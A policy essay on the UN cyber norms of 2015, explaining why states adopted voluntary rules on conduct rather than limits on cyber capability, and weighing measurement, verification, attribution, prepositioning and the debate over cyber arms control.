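# Rules on conduct instead of limits on capability: the UN cyber norms, their record, and their fit for AI

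## What the UN cyber norms are and what they leave unlimited

The UN cyber norms are eleven rules on how states should behave when they use computers and networks. Experts from twenty governments wrote them in 2015, and that December the UN General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by them. The norms are voluntary, so ignoring one does not in itself break any law. Most concern what a state should protect, whom it should help and which systems it should leave alone. None limits the cyber weapons a state may develop, buy or store.

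Arms control has often worked differently, by banning a weapon or limiting how many each side may have. People usually explain this difference by arguing that a cyber weapon's power depends so heavily on its target that negotiators have nothing to count. Judging that explanation requires a few technical terms.

### Why an exploit has no yield

A cyber operation uses code or network access to affect or spy on someone else's computer systems without the owner's permission. In *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, Lin divides these operations by effect into cyberattacks, which alter, disrupt or destroy a system or its data, and espionage, which copies information the owner wants to keep secret.

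Both usually begin with a vulnerability, a weakness in a system. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes in design or programming, though an untrustworthy insider can also plant one. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability to get into a system or take control of it. Once inside, the intruder runs a payload, the code that copies files or wrecks machinery. When the software's supplier learns of the flaw, it can issue a correction, called a patch, and the exploit then fails on every machine whose owner has installed it. A flaw that the supplier does not yet know about is called a "zero-day" because the victim has had zero days to prepare.

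Lin points out that a victim who finds an intruder in the network usually cannot tell whether the intrusion is espionage or an attack, because only the payload distinguishes the two.

By comparison, an engineer can state the explosive yield of a nuclear warhead, the energy it releases, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) without knowing its target. A 100-kiloton warhead has the same yield over a city as over empty ocean, though it would kill far more people over the city. The yield is a property of the warhead, we can learn a good deal from it about how dangerous the warhead is, and the intended victim can do nothing to change it.

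Suppose a state holds an exploit for version 4.1 of a program that runs the pumps in waterworks. The state may be able to cut off the water in a town that uses version 4.1. The same code does nothing to a town that has moved to version 4.2, in which the supplier repaired the flaw, or to a hospital that never used the program. If every waterworks in the world installs the update, the exploit will no longer work against any of them, even though its code hasn't changed.

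In real cases, too, the effect of the code has depended on its target. The Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those then on the internet. Lin observes that it would not have spread to any of them if their owners had already fixed the flaws it relied on. Stuxnet, another worm, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. According to Lin, its makers first tested it at the Israeli nuclear complex at Dimona, because a weapon against industrial machinery may require an accurate replica of the machinery. He writes that a cyber weapon may have no effect without accurate, recent information about its target. It may also work only once, since using it tends to reveal the flaw it exploits.

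Because an exploit's value depends on its target, there is no agreed unit to cap. A treaty that allowed each state fifty exploits, for example, would treat fifty exploits for obsolete software as equal to fifty for the world's power stations, and the next round of patches could reverse which set was more valuable. The technical facts do not establish whether the lack of a unit is why states turned to rules of conduct.

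### Limits on capability and rules on conduct

A capability limit restricts what a state may build, hold or deploy, usually through a ban or a numerical cap. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are capability limits because they forbid a party to have the weapons at all, however peaceful its intentions.

A conduct rule governs what a state may do. For example, India sponsored a UN resolution calling for a convention that would prohibit the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. If the convention banned only their use, the nuclear powers would promise never to fire their warheads but could keep all of them.

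Either kind of rule can be legally binding or voluntary. In December 1998, after nuclear tests in South Asia, the General Assembly noted that the countries concerned had declared moratoriums on further tests, and pressed them to put the commitment in legal form by signing and ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (United Nations, *Adopts 48 Resolutions, 1 Decision, On Wide Range of Disarmament, International Security*, 1998). A moratorium and a treaty can both require a state not to test, but the consequences of a breach differ. A state that violates a treaty in force for it has committed a legal wrong, for which others can demand redress. If it ends a moratorium, it may anger its neighbours and suffer politically, but they have no legal claim against it on that ground.

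The UN cyber norms are voluntary rules of conduct. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which revisited them, says that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other", so a single operation can violate both. If an operation amounts to a use of force against another state, the UN Charter forbids it with or without the norms. The report adds that norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. This is a large concession, because it means the norms add no restriction where the law permits an operation or where states cannot agree whether it does.

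### From a Russian draft to a permanent forum

Russia brought the subject to the UN. In *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, its ambassador, Sergei Lavrov (1998), forwarded a warning from his foreign minister that "information weapons" might come to rival weapons of mass destruction in their effect. The attached draft resolution invited governments to consider, among other things, a legal ban on developing or producing the most dangerous of these weapons, which would have been a capability limit. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote that December, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), omitted the ban and invited members' views only on "international principles" for making networks more secure.

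Three kinds of body have carried on the work since then. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a small committee of government-appointed experts that meets in private and issues a substantive report only if every member agrees. An Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to any UN member state. The Global Mechanism, the newest, is also open to all member states and has no end date. A fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2019), describes the earlier groups, and UNODA's *ICT security* continues the list through the second working group.

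| Years | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | General Assembly | First resolution on information security, from a Russian draft |
| 2004–2005 | First GGE, 15 experts | No agreement |
| 2009–2010 | Second GGE, 15 experts | Report recommending dialogue on norms |
| 2012–2013 | Third GGE, 15 experts | Report affirming that international law applies to cyberspace |
| 2014–2015 | Fourth GGE, 20 experts | Report containing the eleven norms |
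| 2016–2017 | Fifth GGE, 25 experts | No agreement |
| 2019–2021 | Sixth GGE, 25 experts | Report with guidance on the norms |
| 2019–2021 | First OEWG, all states | Consensus report, March 2021 |
| 2021–2025 | Second OEWG, all states | Final report, 11 July 2025 |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism, all states | First substantive session, 20–24 July 2026 |

Two of the six expert groups failed, and there have been eleven norms since 2015. The second working group met for eleven week-long sessions and added none. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts the creation of a permanent forum among the group's main achievements. He advises ICT4Peace, a Swiss organisation that took part in the talks as an outside stakeholder. He hopes the forum will grow into a system in which states review one another's compliance, a function it does not yet have.

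The Global Mechanism will run in five-year cycles, with a plenary session each year and a review conference in the fifth. Two thematic groups, one on specific security problems and one on helping poorer states build up their defences, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's schedule. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* stresses that decisions require consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto. It also describes an old dispute that continues unchanged in the new forum, between states that consider the existing norms sufficient and want them carried out and states that want new, legally binding obligations. Russia is in the second camp and pressed for binding agreements at the July session, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Most states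 see no need for a new treaty, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. A treaty might still contain only conduct rules, because making a rule binding does not turn it into a capability limit.

### The eleven norms

The norms carry the letters (a) to (k), from their place in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report, which Savage, in *2015 GGE Norms*, reproduces in full. "Critical infrastructure" in the list means the systems on which essential public services depend, such as power, water and hospitals; each state decides for itself which of its systems qualify. Reduced to a phrase each, and addressed to a state, the norms are these:

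- (a) Cooperate with other states to make the use of information technology more stable and secure.
- (b) Weigh all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible.
- (c) Do not knowingly let your territory be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts.
- (d) Help other states to share information and to prosecute criminal and terrorist uses.
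- (e) Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression.
- (f) Do not intentionally damage or impair critical infrastructure contrary to international law.
- (g) Protect your own critical infrastructure.
- (h) Answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack.
- (i) Keep the supply chain for technology trustworthy, and try to stop malicious tools from spreading.
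- (j) Encourage people to report vulnerabilities, and share the remedies.
- (k) Do not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, and do not use your own to attack anyone.

Only two of the eleven norms, (f) and (k), name systems that a state should not harm. Norm (c) covers what a state tolerates on its own territory. The rest are mostly duties to cooperate and to secure systems at home, and a government could appear to meet several of them through domestic spending.

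Two of the norms do touch on capability. Under norm (i), states should try to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools, and "proliferation" is a term from arms control. But a state that builds an arsenal of exploits and keeps it secure has not spread anything. Norm (j) goes a little further, since a vulnerability reported to the supplier will probably soon be unusable. Each report is in that sense a small act of disarmament. But states need only "encourage" such reports, and the norm does not oblige intelligence agencies to disclose the flaws they have found.

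The norms therefore leave states largely free to do anything short of using a cyber capability. A state may hire and train as many operators as it can afford, buy exploits on the commercial market, test them on replicas and store them for years. The norms do not mention espionage between states by name. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), governments recalled that a number of states were developing cyber capabilities for military purposes, and responded by stressing lawful and peaceful use. They expressed concern at greater length about the growing trade in intrusion tools, but insisted that such tools have lawful uses and that measures against the trade should not harm the ability of states, particularly developing countries, to obtain and use technology for lawful purposes. A limit on capabilities seems unlikely to follow from these positions.

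This history raises three questions. The first is whether states chose conduct rules because they could not measure capability, or whether they had other reasons and used the measurement problem as a respectable explanation. The Russian draft of 1998 gives some reason to suspect the latter, since a ban requires a definition of the weapon but not a way to count it. The second is whether the norms have restrained anyone. Meyer thinks states have frequently broken them, and he cites the apparently widespread practice of planting malware in adversaries' power grids and water systems. The third is whether such rules suit artificial intelligence, now that AI systems can carry out parts of a cyber operation themselves. EU Cyber Direct warns that this autonomy strains norms written with human operators in mind. An AI system, unlike an exploit, might also have a cyber capability that someone can measure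 before anyone has picked a target, a possibility the drafters of 2015 had no occasion to consider.

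## The argument for limiting conduct when capability cannot be measured

The usual defence of the UN approach begins with the missing unit. If nobody can say how much cyber power a state holds, negotiators should leave the tools alone and write rules about what states do with them. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. To limit a capability, states need a definition of the thing they are limiting, a unit, a count, and a way to check that everyone is keeping to the limit.
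2. Cyber tools supply none of these reliably.
3. So states cannot write a workable limit on cyber tools.
4. States can observe attacks on named targets, such as power stations and hospitals.
5. States can police a rule if they can observe breaches of it.
6. So states should agree not to attack named targets, and leave the tools unlimited.

Nye (2017), in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, argues that whether a program is a weapon depends on intent. He thinks it would therefore be difficult to forbid states to design or possess a particular program, or even to implant it in a foreign network for espionage. He would instead make certain targets taboo. The United States took this approach when it proposed that states promise not to use cyber tools against civilian facilities in peacetime, and Nye says the UN experts adopted it in 2015.

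*Rules of the Cyber Road for America and Russia*, Nye's 2019 Project Syndicate column, says that a weapon and a non-weapon may differ by a single line of code, or only by what the user intends. An inspector who could read the program would find the line of code, so the difficulty there is getting permission to read it. But reading the whole program would not reveal the user's intent. For example, a company may pay a specialist to break into its network and report the weak points, and that specialist may run exactly the same program as a foreign intelligence service.

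Nye's argument is about definition and checking. It would still hold if someone invented a unit of cyber power, because negotiators would still have to agree on which programs to measure. People often confuse it with the different point that an exploit has no fixed yield.

### Bans, caps and poison gas

A numerical cap on a capability needs a unit to count, but a ban does not, because it sets the permitted number at zero, which is the same in any unit. A ban can also survive with weak verification, as the Biological Weapons Convention has. The Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in the 1970s despite the convention, but Nye thinks it still has some effect, because a state that wants such weapons must now work in secret and can expect wide condemnation if the evidence leaks. The lack of a unit therefore rules out a numerical cap on cyber tools but not a ban, which would have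 to fail for other reasons.

The history of chemical weapons also complicates the argument. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but let states keep them, even though an inspector can count gas shells. Governments have thus chosen a conduct rule for a weapon they could measure, so difficulty with measurement is at most one of the reasons for choosing such rules. The negotiating record is the place to check whether it was the reason in the UN talks.

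The protocol also suggests that a rule on conduct may depend on the capabilities it does not limit. In *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace?*, Dahinden (2022) notes that both sides in Europe held large chemical arsenals during the Second World War. He thinks the fear of retaliation did at least as much as the legal prohibition to prevent their use. He likewise prefers a ban on the first use of cyber weapons to a ban on possessing them, because a state that keeps its weapons can threaten to retaliate in kind.

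### Defining, counting and checking cyber tools

Lawyers have had trouble defining a cyber weapon. *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons* (Tsagourias and Biggio, 2022) examines the definition in the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber operations by a group of international lawyers. The definition covers software designed, used or intended to be used to injure people or to damage or destroy objects. Loss of function counts as damage only if the owner has to replace components or reinstall the system. Under this definition, Stuxnet is a weapon because it broke Iranian centrifuges, but Shamoon is not, although the virus deleted data from more than 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

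Tsagourias and Biggio find this too narrow and would include tools that incapacitate or neutralise a system without breaking it. States could settle such a disagreement by negotiation, as they have settled which chemicals a treaty covers. They could also regulate only payloads, as the same chapter suggests, and ignore the code that spreads the malware or lets it in. But both definitions refer to what somebody designed or intended the software to do, and a payload that erases files may closely resemble an administrator's tool for clearing old disks. States could therefore agree on a definition, but applying it to a particular program will often require knowing its owner's plans.

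Counting is harder because, as Dahinden notes, cyberspace has no equivalent of tanks or submarines that an observer could add up. Code can also be copied with almost no effort, so a state with a thousand copies of an exploit is no better armed than a state with one. Capping the number of people in military cyber units would be a crude alternative, since a small skilled team may be more capable than a large unskilled one, and a government could move its operators to a civilian agency or a contractor. HCSS's *Cyber Arms Watch*, an index of 60 states, compares what each government declares about its offensive capabilities with what outsiders believe it has, which is useful for measuring candour but does not provide an inventory.

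The most serious obstacle is verification. Tsagourias and Biggio examine whether each method that arms controllers have used to check nuclear weapons would work on malware.

States have long watched one another from a distance with satellites, radar and seismic sensors. The nearest cyber equivalent is to monitor network traffic for signs of an attack, which becomes less effective as the volume of data grows. A state could learn more by breaking into the other side's computers, but that would be the same kind of intrusion it was checking for. On-site inspectors with real access to a network could read secrets unrelated to the treaty, but if the host encrypted everything, they would have little to inspect. A state could also hide malware from inspectors on a USB stick or on a computer in a third country.

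That leaves the exchange of data, which worked well for missiles. A state can show an inspector a missile without losing the use of it, but if it shows an inspector its malware, antivirus companies can learn to recognise the code, suppliers can repair the flaw, and the weapon stops working. Disclosure would therefore serve a ban by disarming the owner, but under a cap, which lets each party keep some weapons, no state would sensibly declare the ones it meant to keep.

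These failures may not be permanent. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* notes that policing secret nuclear work across a country as large as the Soviet Union also once looked daunting. American aircraft carrying radiological sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and better sensors later helped arms control once negotiators had found new ways to build agreements around them. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because a nuclear explosion scatters particles that a foreign aircraft can collect, while a team testing an exploit on a replica of its target in a locked building may emit nothing that a foreign sensor could detect. Nobody has yet proposed an obvious substitute for that physical evidence.

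### How much damage is damage?

The case against a cap on cyber tools is therefore sound, and so, for now, is most of the case against a ban. The other half of the argument is that rules against attacks avoid the measurement problem because attacks are observable, but such rules avoid only part of it.

Under norm (f), states should not damage or impair critical infrastructure, so somebody has to decide how much harm counts. Suppose an intruder freezes a hospital's appointment system. If it is frozen for ten minutes, the staff use paper. If it is frozen for ten days, patients miss operations and some may die. Most people would call only the longer outage an impairment, but the norm sets no threshold. Shamoon wiped the data on 30,000 machines, which was not damage by the Tallinn Manual's test, but the word "impair" in norm (f) seems broader.

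By 2021 Nye himself was proposing an approach that required judging quantity. That June, President Biden had given President Putin a list of sixteen areas of infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. In *US-Russian Cyber Stability Needs ‘Drunken Party’ Approach*, Nye (2021) remarked that the areas were very broad and recommended warnings based on how much damage an attack did. He compared this to telling the hosts of a drunken party that you will call the police if the noise gets too loud, which may get them to turn the music down but won't stop it.

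A rule based on the scale of the harm still requires measurement, but harm is easier to measure than capability. It has already happened, to known machines in a known place, and the victim can report it in ordinary units, such as hours without power, patients turned away, or the cost of repairs. States lack an agreed threshold, however. Project Syndicate's *Can Cyberwarfare Be Regulated?* observes that there is no agreement on the scale of a cyber conflict or on how it compares with traditional military measures. Governments could in principle negotiate a threshold for damage, though not one for the power of an exploit. They may prefer not to publish a threshold, because attackers would then know how much damage they could do without consequences. Critics similarly complained that Biden's list might imply that anything missing from it was an acceptable target.

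### From inspection to attribution

A rule against attacks also shifts the checking from the inspectors who would verify a capability limit to investigators. Inspectors look for forbidden weapons before anyone is harmed, but investigators start after an attack and must work out who carried it out, which the culprit usually wants to hide.

Governments can blame the wrong party for a cyberattack. *Keep Dreaming* (Burgers and Robinson, 2018) describes Solar Sunrise, an investigation the US government began during the Clinton presidency after someone broke into its computers. Officials presumed that Iraq was responsible and acted on that belief for several days, but the intruders were four teenagers, two of them American, one Canadian and one Israeli. Burgers and Robinson add that an attacker can also deliberately copy another group's methods so that the evidence points to the wrong state.

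A victim that correctly identifies its attacker may still keep quiet. James Van de Velde, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests* that the United States would often not formally protest a breach, because a protest could reveal the forensic method that exposed it. Policing a rule therefore takes more than observing an attack, which the argument treats as sufficient. Someone must also identify the attacker, be willing to say so, and persuade others.

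Checking after the event also gives no warning of a build-up. Burgers and Robinson point out that an observer can monitor a nuclear missile silo and see its hatch open before a launch, but that cyberspace has no equivalent. An inspector who counts sixty missiles where a treaty allows fifty has found a breach while all sixty are still in their silos. Under norm (f), an inspector could not tell a state that means to keep its word from one that plans to black out its neighbour until the blackout happened. Because a conduct rule does not limit arsenals, it is compatible with an arms race, and states that cannot see one another's arsenals may well assume the worst about them.

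### Prepositioning

Prepositioning is a stage between owning a cyber tool and using it. In peacetime, a state gains access to another state's systems or places malware in them so that it could disrupt them later. Van de Velde says that states need to put such tools in place before a crisis starts. An attacker who waits until a war begins may need months to break into a well-defended network.

Suppose engineers at an electricity company find foreign code in the network that controls their substations. In the two years it has been there, it has copied wiring diagrams and passwords but changed nothing. The diagrams could help a spy learn how the grid works or help a saboteur switch it off, and the government that sent the code may not have decided yet which it wants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* notes that intruders particularly value information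 that helps them penetrate further systems. Successful spying is therefore also preparation for an attack, whatever the spy's orders.

Neither kind of rule deals well with this code. A capability limit might treat it as a deployed weapon, but the victim would have to show that it was a weapon. It doesn't breach a rule against damage, because it damages nothing. The UN norms don't mention espionage between states, so the intruder can also excuse the code as espionage. In *Is Cybersecurity Like Arms Control?*, Nye (2015) expected agreement on espionage and on "preparing the battlefield" to take longer than agreement on other issues. The Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure have since made the problem urgent.

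This gap weakens the conduct approach more than the lack of a precise threshold does. The only time a victim can find the means of attack before the harm is done is when an implant is already in place, in a power grid for example, but has not been used. A rule against damage gives the victim no grounds for complaint at that stage.

A rule about which systems are off limits might work better. Dahinden discusses "de-targeting", an agreement to exempt certain systems from cyberattack, including nuclear weapons infrastructure, military warning systems and command centres. States could go further and promise to stay out of such systems entirely. Nobody would then have to establish what an intruder intended, because any intrusion would break the promise. But states would also have to give up spying on those systems, which are the ones an intelligence service most wants to see. A narrower promise,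 covering the controllers that run dams or the safety equipment in chemical plants, would sacrifice less intelligence. The victim would still have to find and identify the intruder.

### When it pays to comply

The weaknesses described so far can be put into a single condition. Take a state that cares only about gains and losses and is considering one breach of a conduct rule. It complies when

gain < (chance of detection) × (chance of accepted attribution) × (cost of the response)

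The chance of detection is the chance that the victim notices the operation. "Accepted attribution" means that a victim that has noticed the operation names the right state, and enough other governments believe it to support a response. The penalty is what the offender loses because of the response.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of accepted attribution is 0.5, and the response would impose a loss of 10 on the offender. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. A state that would gain 5 from breaching the rule has a net gain of 1 on average, so it breaches. The table changes one factor at a time.

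| Change | Expected cost | State with a gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 | Breaches |
| Certain detection | 1.0 × 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Is indifferent |
| More convincing attribution | 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6 | Complies |
| Less convincing attribution | 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 | Breaches |
| Costlier response | 0.8 × 0.5 × 13 = 5.2 | Complies |

Better detection helps least here because detection is already high. Even if the victim noticed every operation, the offender would still break even. The victim would do better to raise the chance of accepted attribution above 0.625 or the penalty imposed by its response above 12.5. But suppose the victim has only a 0.2 chance of finding a quiet implant and would answer its mere presence with a mild protest that imposes a penalty of 2. The expected penalty is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2, so almost any gain makes the intrusion worthwhile.

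Attribution depends on politics as well as forensic skill, because a government that keeps its evidence secret needs others to take its word. AI agents may change attribution too. A single figure for the harm a response would do to the attacker also understates the uncertainty. Borghard and Lonergan argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that a state may have no suitable cyber tool ready when it wants to retaliate, and that even if it has one, it cannot be sure what the tool will do. A victim can also respond by other means, and Nye suggests sanctions, freezing the bank accounts of people close to the offending government, and releasing embarrassing information about them. In 2021, he thought the lack of strong American responses to attacks from Russia showed that the Biden administration had not established deterrence.

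Strengthening one factor can weaken another. An ally that would sign a joint statement on moderate evidence will probably want much better evidence before joining heavy sanctions, so a harsher response may lower the chance that the attribution is accepted. Compliance also depends on the attacker's gain, the left-hand side of the condition. If a power company can restore supply in an hour, an attacker gains less by cutting it off. In the original example, lowering the gain from 5 to 3 would secure compliance without any improvement in detection, attribution or punishment.

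The condition leaves out several things that lead real states to comply. One is reputation, which Nye lists with fear and domestic politics among the reasons that states accept restraint. If a state is caught breaking one promise, others may trust it less in unrelated matters. If that loss is worth 3, the total loss from being caught is 13, the expected loss rises to 0.8 × 0.5 × 13 = 5.2, and the state with a gain of 5 now complies. States also deal with each other repeatedly, so a breach today can lead the other side to abandon restraint for years. Political scientists have run computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any single round, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Nye points out that when the players met repeatedly, the best strategy was to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move.

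An attack can hurt the attacker as well as the victim, even if nobody finds the culprit. China-US Focus describes this as "entanglement". A state that disabled the internet's address system, for instance, would lose its own online trade. If that loss were worth 2 in the example, the attacker's expected cost would rise from 4 to 6, because the loss is certain. Entanglement protects shared systems well but does little to protect another country's waterworks.

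Habit, by contrast, can stop a government from doing the calculation at all. Nye writes that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Eisenhower in 1954 and 1955 that defending Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam and islands near Taiwan would require nuclear weapons. Eisenhower refused, partly because he feared consequences he could not foresee. Over the following decades that caution became a norm, and a leader who now considered using a nuclear weapon would face consequences for violating it that Eisenhower did not. Nye thought in 2017 that cyber norms were much less developed and that only small elites had internalized them. Habit therefore offers some hope that conduct rules will grow stronger with time, but little reason to expect much of them early on.

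### The dispute over cyber arms control

Scholars disagree about whether rules on conduct count as arms control and whether they can work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* lists four obstacles to such agreements, which are the difficulty of measuring states' relative strength, uncertainty about the effects of cyber weapons, the difficulty of monitoring compliance, and weak enforcement. Rules on conduct partly avoid the need to measure strength, but they are just as hard to monitor and enforce as limits on capability.

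Burgers and Robinson think cyber arms control is not viable. A country that restrained only itself would damage its own industry and lose talent abroad. If many countries agreed to restraint, each could cheat, because the research that produces weapons also produces defences and no country will give it up. They recall the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Opponents printed the source code of one encryption program in a book, and anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild it. They argue that security updates spread weapons too. When Apple issues one, researchers compare the new software with the old to find the flaw it fixed, and then they know how to attack anyone who has not updated.

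These are good reasons to doubt limits on making, holding or spreading cyber tools. They apply little to a promise not to attack hospitals, which a state can keep without giving up any research. Burgers and Robinson also regard attribution as too inaccurate to deter cheating, and this objection does apply to rules on conduct. But it seems too strong as a general claim. A conduct rule can work with imperfect attribution if the response is severe enough or the temptation to cheat is small enough. Investigators also have more time and more reason to persist after an attack on a national grid than after a minor intrusion.

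At the other end of the debate, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, whom Futter cites, advocates a binding convention on cyber war. In her view, a successful treaty would have to attract broad participation, set rules that states can carry out with current technology, provide credible information and impose serious consequences for violations. The argument that this is feasible despite weak verification is that the treaty could restrict the use of cyber weapons but not their possession, so nobody would need to search for hidden arsenals. The parties would need to establish who was responsible after an attack, and they could pool their experts in a joint body to do it. Waiting for that finding is safer than it would be with nuclear weapons, because a cyberattack is unlikely to do such widespread and irreversible harm.

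Such a convention would be a conduct rule with legal force. Its supporters and Nye would both restrict attacks rather than tools, but they disagree about whether to make the restriction binding. A joint body might well make attribution more likely to be accepted, since a finding by many states is more credible than an accusation by one. But the evidence would often come from intelligence agencies that don't share it, and a major power is unlikely to join a body that may find it responsible for an attack. Dahinden, who is sympathetic to arms control, thinks the main players' unwillingness to bind themselves is a larger problem than any technical difficulty.

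In *What does cyber arms control look like?*, Futter (2020) recommends many small measures in place of one treaty. He uses the 1961 definition of arms control by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, which includes all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely or less destructive. That definition covers hotlines, unilateral moratoriums, private understandings, and public warnings about attacks on hospitals. Futter would direct these measures at particular targets or actions, because cyber weapons are too varied and secret to control directly. He admits that detecting cheating and enforcing agreements will remain difficult and may get harder.

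Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for starting small. Dahinden recalls that in 1946 the United States proposed to give up its nuclear weapons under strict international inspection, and the Soviet Union refused. Progress came from 1963 onwards, with a partial test ban and a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. Futter suggests that states might have to overlook cyber espionage to deal with more serious dangers, but this carries a risk. Preparation for an attack can look exactly like espionage, so a state that ignored all spying would also ignore some of the dangers it had hoped to control.

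Van de Velde's criticism in The Cipher Brief is the most hostile. He argues that a pledge to spare critical infrastructure would bind the law-abiding United States while leaving Russia free to break it in secret. He says the pledge would add nothing in peacetime, because damaging another country's infrastructure is already illegal, and that countries might not keep it in wartime. He also argues that American officials would veto espionage tools that could be used for attack, and the country would fall behind.

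Parts of this argument are hard to reconcile. If the pledge forbids only what the law already forbids, then keeping it does not stop the United States from doing anything it was entitled to do. The loss that Van de Velde fears would come from American officials reading a promise about damage as a promise about spying, and Washington could prevent that by stating what it had and had not agreed to. Nye would add that a shared norm helps the victim of a breach, because it gives other governments a standard to cite when they penalize the violator. But Van de Velde's argument about prepositioning is stronger. If one state plants code in its rival's power grid and the rival holds back out of scruple, the first gains a threat that the second cannot match in kind, and a norm that covers only damage does not correct that imbalance.

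## What the UN texts and negotiations show

Van de Velde's argument about prepositioning assumes that a pledge to spare critical infrastructure covers only damage. Norm (f), the pledge states made in 2015, also covers activity that "otherwise impairs" infrastructure, but a legal qualification narrows it considerably. When UN experts revisited the norms in 2021, they kept the wording and added guidance on how to apply it.

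### Norm (f), phrase by phrase

Under norm (f), a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" the activity the norm describes. A state breaches it if its own soldiers carry out an attack, or if it pays a criminal gang to do so and knows what the gang is planning. If it merely ignores the gang, norm (c), on the use of a state's territory, applies instead. The 2021 experts explained that a state which learns of wrongful activity on its territory should take reasonable steps, within its means, to end it, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. Support and toleration can be hard to tell apart. If a security service leaves hackers alone in return for an occasional favour, an outsider would struggle to prove that this amounted to support.

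To breach norm (f), the activity must also be contrary to the state's "obligations under international law". Suppose two states are at war, and one uses code to shut down a power station that supplies the other's army. The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The shutdown may therefore be lawful, in which case it doesn't breach norm (f). Outside war, international law forbids a state to use force against another or to interfere coercively in its affairs, but governments disagree about operations that do neither. France holds that breaking into another state's systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain denies that a separate rule of sovereignty exists. An operation that slows a port's computers for an afternoon might therefore breach norm (f) on the French view but not the British one.

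Even a norm that forbids only what the law already forbids can serve a purpose. The United Nations report of 2015 says that norms set standards and allow other countries to assess "the activities and intentions of States". Diplomats often leave out the qualification "contrary to international law" when they appeal to the norm. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records the European Union telling other governments in July, without that qualification, that under the norms states should not use tools such as ransomware to disrupt critical infrastructure. If enough governments talk this way, they may come to hold each other to a broader norm than the one they wrote.

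It is also somewhat unclear what a state has to intend to breach norm (f), because "intentionally" comes before "damages" but not before "otherwise impairs". Suppose an intelligence service writes a worm to disable an army depot, and the worm spreads and locks the records of a hospital the service did not mean to harm. If "intentionally" applies to both verbs, the service has not breached the norm, however reckless it was. If it applies only to "damages", the locked records may count as impairment whatever the service intended. The experts repeated the phrase in 2021 without settling the point. They also did not set a minimum level of harm, although they encouraged states to classify incidents by scale and seriousness.

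Van de Velde is right that the text of the norm does not cover an unused implant in a power grid, but the 2021 guidance goes a little further. It encourages governments to adopt laws and policies for any operation that "may impact" another state's critical infrastructure, so that someone reviews the operation against the norm. Because an implant may well affect the grid later, a government that followed the guidance would have to review it before installing it. The guidance also assumes that states run such operations.

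The norm protects whatever infrastructure the victim state has designated as critical. The experts listed health care, energy, water, finance and elections among their examples, and said that leaving a sector off their list did not condone attacks on it. Ghana told the July meeting that it had identified 13 critical sectors, while Kiribati said it was still identifying its critical infrastructure for the first time. States can share their lists but don't have to, so an attacker may not know whether a system is protected. A victim could also add the system to its list after the attack.

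### The missing word "peacetime"

None of the eleven UN norms contains the word "peacetime", though people often describe them as rules for peacetime. That qualifier comes from the American proposals that preceded them. In a speech in Seoul in May 2015, the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, proposed principles that he said would contribute to stability "in time of peace". The first was that no country should conduct or knowingly support online activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or impedes its use. The UN experts finished their report the following month. Their norm (f) closely resembles Kerry's first principle, but they added a reference to international law and left out the reference to peace.

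A dispute over the law of war may explain why norm (f) is not restricted to peacetime. James Lewis, an American who was rapporteur to the expert groups of 2010, 2013 and 2015, describes the dispute in *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. Russia and China objected to naming the law of armed conflict in the 2015 report, arguing that this would legitimise conflict in cyberspace. They could have made the same objection to a norm restricted to peacetime, because it would have implied that attacks on infrastructure were acceptable in war. Lewis does not give this as the reason for the norm's wording, but it would fit his account. The experts did include the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction in the report, without saying that they came from the law of armed conflict.

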